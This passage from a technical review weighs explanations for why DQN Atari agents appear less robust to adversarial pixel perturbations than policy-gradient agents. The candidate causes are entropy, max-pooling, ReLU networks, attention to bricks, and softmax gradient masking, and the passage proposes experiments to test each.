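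But DQN agents also explore by making random moves. At the end of training, 1% of moves were random in the CAR-DQN experiments, compared with 10% for the 2013 agent. One would expect the 2013 agent to recover better from mistakes, which would be simple to check.

TRPO's objective contains no entropy term, yet the TRPO agents in 2017 held up better than the DQN agents, which is evidence against the entropy bonus as the explanation. Sun and colleagues found that a larger entropy weight helped agents learn simulated robot tasks, but a second network was attacking those agents as they learned, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. The entropy explanation remains untested for vanilla Atari agents. A test would need to compare agents that differ only in entropy weight under the same attack.

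### Network design

The other reason Oikarinen and colleagues give is the max-pooling in their A3C agent's network, which limits how much a perturbation can grow as it passes through. If the four values in a block are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and the attacker can change each by 0.02, the maximum changes by at most 0.02. A filter that weights the same values by 1, −1, 1 and −1 outputs 0.2, and the attacker can change that output by 0.08. Pooling may therefore shrink the denominator of the radius. Training can undo this benefit, because later layers can learn larger weights.

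Network design does not seem to be the whole explanation. In their 2017 comparison, Huang and colleagues used the same network, without pooling, for all three algorithms, and the DQN agents still did worse under attack. Sun and colleagues gave their DQN and A2C agents the same convolutional layers, and the DQN agents were again weaker on most of the games where the two can be compared.

Network design may still explain why Oikarinen's A3C agent did so much better than the A2C agents, and why the gap between DQN and A3C was so wide in that study. The same researchers also tested vanilla PPO agents on three games from ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. On the levels they had trained on, these agents kept between 76% and 85% of their scores at 1/255, and between 29% and 40% at 5/255. The agents used a much larger network, IMPALA-CNN, which also contains max-pooling.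 The researchers tested no DQN agent on these games, so pooling and policy gradients could explain the result equally well. The pooling explanation is plausible, and training one DQN agent with pooling and one without would test it.

Sun and colleagues point out that the usual DQN network has far fewer layers than modern image classifiers, and that larger networks tend to be more robust even with ordinary training. This could explain why Atari agents fail at such small perturbation budgets, but not why algorithms that use the same network architecture would differ.

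More direct evidence that the form of the network matters comes from two small control tasks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared a Double DQN agent with an agent that learned Q-values without a deep network. The second agent estimated each Q-value by adding up radial basis functions, which are smooth bell-shaped curves centred on a grid of points. The tasks were CartPole, which has four inputs, and Mountain Car, which has two inputs and in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill.

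The agent with the smooth curves held up better than the Double DQN agent under four kinds of attack. Pattanaik and colleagues attribute this to the deep network's ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. These units make the network's function a set of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Its slope can therefore change abruptly, and a small change to the input may be enough to change which action ranks first.

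Both agents learned Q-values, so value-based learning alone did not make the deep network fragile. But the agents differed in more than the smoothness of their Q-functions. The agent with the smooth curves probably had no memory of past frames and no second network to compute the targets, because Pattanaik and colleagues write that such agents typically don't use them. It trained for 40,000 steps on CartPole and 60,000 on Mountain Car, while Double DQN trained for 50,000 and 40,000. These tasks also have only two or four inputs, so the attacker has little of the advantage that comes from adding up thousands of tiny changes. The experiment shows that the form of the Q-function can matter on small tasks, but not whether a smoother network would protect an Atari agent.

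### What the networks respond to

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compares value-based and policy-gradient agents under better controls than any of the attack experiments. It covers ten agents trained with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average. All the agents had identical networks, and the games were Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man.

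To find which objects on the screen influenced each network, the researchers worked back from the network's output through its layers and scored each pixel by how much it contributed to that output. They added up the scores for each object, such as the ball or the paddle, over 50 screens. They call an object's share of the total the agent's attention to it.

In Breakout, all four algorithms moved their attention to the ball and the paddle early in training. The two value-based algorithms later returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention. For A2C and PPO, the bricks' share stayed near 20%.

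Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and had each agent play ten games after every million steps of training. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Changing the score display and the wall, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, had no measurable effect on any agent. Skill cannot explain the result, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points in normal play, as did A2C and PPO. DQN scored about 200.

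A value-based agent may depend on the bricks because a Q-value forecasts future points, and the remaining bricks help predict how many points are left to win. A policy needs to know only where to move the paddle. But the A2C and PPO agents also had critics that forecast future points, and these critics shared all but the last layer with the policy, which weakens this explanation. Beylier and colleagues found a partial explanation in the replay buffer, DQN's memory of past frames.

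A difference of this kind could affect the radius. If the bricks influence the gap between the Q-values of "left" and "right", every brick pixel adds to the gradient norm and the attacker can use it to change the gap. If they only shift all the Q-values together, the gap stays the same. The agents played worse in the recolouring test, which suggests that at least some of the influence reaches the gap.

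The study shows that value-based agents on Breakout can depend on features that policy-gradient agents mostly ignore, but not that value-based agents are more vulnerable to fast-gradient attacks. The new brick colours were a large, visible change that was not computed to do harm, and the researchers tested the effect on play in only one Atari game. They also treated each algorithm's usual settings as part of the algorithm, so the cause could be the size of the buffer and have little to do with learning values. Reliance on different features is therefore a plausible but untested explanation of the 2017 ranking.

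### Flaws in the attack

Gradient masking can also make an agent look robust, by leaving the attack with a poor gradient to follow. The FGSM gradient weights each rival action by its softmax probability. With one rival and a lead of D, that probability is 1 / (1 + exp(D)), which falls quickly:

| Lead D | Rival's probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 104 | about 10⁻⁴⁵ |

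Softmax saturation can defeat FGSM when gradient values round to zero. Small values alone don't matter, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top action's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17, and the part of the gradient that would lower that logit disappears. Past a lead of about 104, the rival action's probability rounds to zero as well, so the whole gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the screen unchanged. PGD fails in the same way unless its random starting point gives it a usable gradient.

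Whether an agent's outputs reach this range depends on their scale. On Pong, the rewards are 1 and −1 and arrive many decisions apart, so a DQN agent's Q-values stay within a few points of zero and the softmax is far from saturated. An agent trained on the raw scores of RoadRunner, where returns run to tens of thousands, could easily have gaps above 104 between its Q-values. A softmax attack would then have no effect at any radius. DQN's usual reward clipping prevents this.

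Policy-gradient agents are at greater risk of saturation. With an entropy weight of 0.01, a difference of 0.2 in advantage corresponds to a logit lead of 20, and TRPO has no entropy bonus to limit the lead. Real leads are probably smaller, because the updates shrink as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Still, saturation would tend to weaken the attack on A3C, TRPO and PPO agents and leave the attack on DQN at full strength. That would produce the 2017 ranking even if all the agents had the same radius.

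The evidence for gradient masking is mixed. White-box attacks did more damage than transferred ones in 2017, which counts somewhat against masking. Oikarinen's A3C agent also lost most of its points once the attack budget reached 5/255, so its gradients cannot have been zero on every screen. But PA-AD did far more damage than MinBest to an A2C agent on BankHeist, and not to a DQN agent. Planning ahead could explain that, but so could the different objective PA-AD uses for its gradient step.

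On CartPole and Mountain Car, Pattanaik and colleagues tried several random perturbations on each observation and kept the one that led to the action with the lowest Q-value. This beat the gradient-based attack of Huang and colleagues, which is another hint that the gradient may be the problem. But these tasks have only two or four inputs to search over, and the random method also tests each perturbation before choosing one, which FGSM does not.

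It is therefore plausible that saturation made policy-gradient agents look more robust than they are, and a simple change to the attack would test this. The attacker can reduce the gap f(k) − f(b) directly instead of using the cross-entropy. This gap does not involve the softmax, so its gradient is the g in the radius formula and does not shrink as the lead grows. Running both attacks on the same DQN, A3C and PPO agents would show how much of DQN's disadvantage comes from the softmax.
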